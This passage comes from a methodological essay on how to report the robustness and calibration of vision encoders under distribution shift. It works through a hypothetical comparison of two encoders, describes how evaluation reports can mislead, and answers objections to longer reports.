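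6. One measure of how well confidence ranks errors, such as AUROC or accuracy at a fixed coverage. A well-calibrated classifier can still give every image the same confidence.

7. The number of seeds and what they vary. Corley and colleagues ask for the mean and spread over at least three complete repeats where that is affordable, or a statement that the result comes from a single run. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) is a good model here. It lists what each "±" measures, and explains that one column has no error bar because each variant has a single encoder and the probe has no seed of its own.

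8. The output for every image under every condition. This lets readers compute paired differences and catch mistakes. In Siméoni and colleagues' results, for example, the tiny and small DINOv3 ConvNeXts have identical scores on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at both resolutions, but different clean scores. That looks like a copying error, and the per-image outputs would settle it.

The files can be small because accuracy, ECE, log loss and the Brier score need only four values per image: the predicted label, its confidence, the probability of the correct class and the sum of the squared probabilities. For ImageNet and all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, these values take up about 50 MB per classifier, or 100 MB with the temperature-scaled versions.

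Lehmann and colleagues come close to this standard in their own study. They report ECE, log loss, the Brier score, the signed gap and two measures of selective prediction, at five severities. But they tabulate only ECE for each encoder under every shift, and they show shifted accuracy in plots, so a reader can't easily calculate an accuracy-adjusted score.

### A filled-in example

Encoders P and Q are hypothetical. The clean test has 10,000 images, and the fog and blur tests use copies of the same images with those corruptions applied. Each encoder has its own linear probe, whose regularization penalty is chosen by log loss after temperature scaling on separate clean images. Effective robustness is measured against a line fitted to the probit-transformed clean and shifted accuracies of 60 other classifiers. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses 15 equal-count bins, and arrows show the change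 from temperature scaling.

| Item | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (95% interval) | 85.0% (±0.7) | 85.0% (±0.7) |
| Fog accuracy (effective robustness) | 74.0% (+3.0) | 70.0% (−1.0) |
| Mild blur | 82.0% (+4.0) | 76.0% (−2.0) |
| Strong blur | 48.0% (−2.0) | 54.0% (+4.0) |
| Clean ECE | 0.015 → 0.013 | 0.040 → 0.014 |
| Clean signed gap | +0.01 → 0.00 | −0.04 → 0.00 |
| Fog ECE | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
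| Fog signed gap | +0.10 → +0.09 | +0.06 → +0.11 |
| Fog top-label Brier score | 0.165 → 0.163 | 0.180 → 0.188 |
| Fog accuracy at 80% coverage, unscaled | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Seeds | One released encoder, converged probe | One released encoder, converged probe |
| Per-image outputs | Public | Public |

A full report would also give the calibration and coverage rows for blur.

On clean images, 400 were classified correctly only with P and 400 only with Q. The difference in clean accuracy is zero, with a 90% interval of ±0.47 points, which is inside the ±0.5 margin that the evaluator set in advance. In fog, 1,000 images were classified correctly only with P and 600 only with Q, so accuracy was 4.0 points higher with P (95% interval 3.2 to 4.8).

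These numbers support the claim "With a linear probe, P was 4.0 points more accurate than Q in simulated fog (95% interval 3.2 to 4.8), and their clean accuracies differed by at most 0.5 points."

These results don't support the claim that "P's training method makes encoders more robust and better calibrated". Q is 6 points more accurate under strong blur. Q also has the lower ECE in fog before temperature scaling, which removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the effect of the fog. And because there is only one encoder from each method, the difference could come from the pre-training images or from chance in pre-training, rather than from the method.

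The two encoders have the same clean accuracy, so the trend line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, and effective robustness adds nothing to the comparison between them. It does show how they compare with other classifiers. For example, Q is slightly less accurate in fog than a typical model with 85% clean accuracy.

### How a report can mislead

A report can be misleading even if every number in it is correct. Covering only fog and mild blur would make P look more robust than Q, and covering only strong blur would do the opposite.

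Choosing the shifts after seeing the results can also make noise look like an advantage. If an evaluator tests two equally robust encoders on ten unrelated shifts, each has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three. Corley and colleagues found 401 different benchmarks in their 152 papers, and 35% of the papers with benchmark results used none of the ten most common. Readers would struggle to notice if someone had picked favourable tests, though these figures don't show that anyone did.

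Dropping a test can be legitimate. Lehmann and colleagues left one of six segmentation datasets out of their main analysis because all 15 encoders scored within 0.03 of each other on it. The encoders' rankings on that dataset were also unusually stable under noise, so leaving it out strengthened their conclusion that rankings are unstable. They disclose this and their reason is sound, but reporting averages both with and without the dataset would be better.

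If an evaluator tunes on the test corruptions, the resulting scores no longer estimate accuracy under an unforeseen shift. For example, if the evaluator tries 20 probe settings and keeps the one that does best in fog, the fog score is the best of 20 attempts. Tuning on one set of corruptions is acceptable if the report says so and the test uses different ones.

A report of the relative drop should include the accuracies it was computed from, as the comparison of DINO with the masked autoencoder showed. A third encoder with 60% clean accuracy and 53% in fog would have a relative drop of 11.7%, smaller than P's 12.9%.

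Averaging over severities hides the most useful result in the example, because P and Q both average 65.0% under blur. Averaging over several datasets is also a problem, because the severity levels may not match. Lehmann and colleagues tuned cloud opacity to each dataset. Their blur covers the same number of pixels in every dataset, but a pixel covers a different distance on the ground in each one.

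Evaluators should also not call clean accuracy "unchanged" without giving the difference and a margin. Hendrycks and colleagues called it constant in 2019, although a rise of 0.8 points could have explained about half of their gain on corrupted images.

When several measures are merged into one score, the weights can decide which model ranks first. If a score combines only fog and strong blur, P ranks above Q only when fog gets more than 60% of the weight. Hesse and colleagues let users change the weights of their QUBA score, which helps, but they first combine accuracy ratios from several datasets with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A model with ratios of 0.9 and 0.1 on two datasets would get 0.3, while one with 0.5 on both would get 0.5, although both have an ordinary average of 0.5. The separate results should appear next to any merged score.

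### Objections to longer reports

Measuring robustness and uncertainty separately takes little extra compute, though compute is the most common objection to it. Calibration and ranking scores need almost none, because they use predictions the evaluator already has. Probing frozen encoders is also fast. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, each probe took under an hour after one round of feature extraction for each encoder and dataset.

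Corruption tests do require computing new features. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million test images, about three times as many as the ImageNet training set. By Siméoni and colleagues' figures, the largest DINOv3 model needs about 3.6 trillion operations for one 256-pixel image. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would therefore process ImageNet-C in about 37 hours, compared with the 61,440 GPU hours used to pre-train the model.

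The objection is much stronger for repeated pre-training, which few groups have the compute to do at that scale. The best available answer is to state that the results come from a single run and make a narrower claim. Repeated fine-tuning falls in between, and the compute it needs depends on the size of the encoder.

Too many numbers can also make a report harder to use. Lehmann and colleagues' table of ECE results has 17 columns for each of 16 encoders, and few readers will compare all 272 values. An evaluator can choose in advance two or three headline measures that fit the intended use and put the rest in a supplement. Some measures overlap, as corruption and out-of-domain robustness did in Hesse and colleagues' study, so a short summary could probably lead with one of those two.

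Others may worry that a standard set of tests encourages people to optimise for it. Corley and colleagues accept this risk and suggest updating the shared set in numbered versions and adding held-out places and dates. They also challenge the hope that practice will improve without shared standards, reporting that the number of benchmarks used in only one paper in their corpus rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

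The hardest objection to answer is that the benchmarks may not match real use. Hesse and colleagues call their tests proxies, and Lehmann and colleagues write that simulated corruptions only approximate real shifts. Li, Klein and colleagues note that the usual shifted sets were designed to differ from ImageNet, so they are a weak test of encoders trained on web images. Corley and colleagues add that satellite images from neighbouring places resemble each other, so accuracy can look too high when training and test images come from the same area.

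Some evidence suggests that simulated and real shifts can lead to the same conclusion. Lehmann and colleagues found no accuracy advantage for satellite pre-training under simulated shifts. They cite EarthShift, which found no such advantage over ImageNet pre-training across real changes of place, sensor and date. EarthShift didn't measure calibration, so it can't be used to check Lehmann and colleagues' finding that satellite encoders are more overconfident.

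Separate results for each shift let users pick the conditions closest to their own, though they don't make the benchmark more realistic. Users can also label some of their own images and test the classifier on them. With 400 images and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% interval is about ±4.5 points. That is too wide to distinguish P from Q in fog, but narrow enough to show that a classifier with 85% accuracy on the benchmark gets only about 70% on the user's images.
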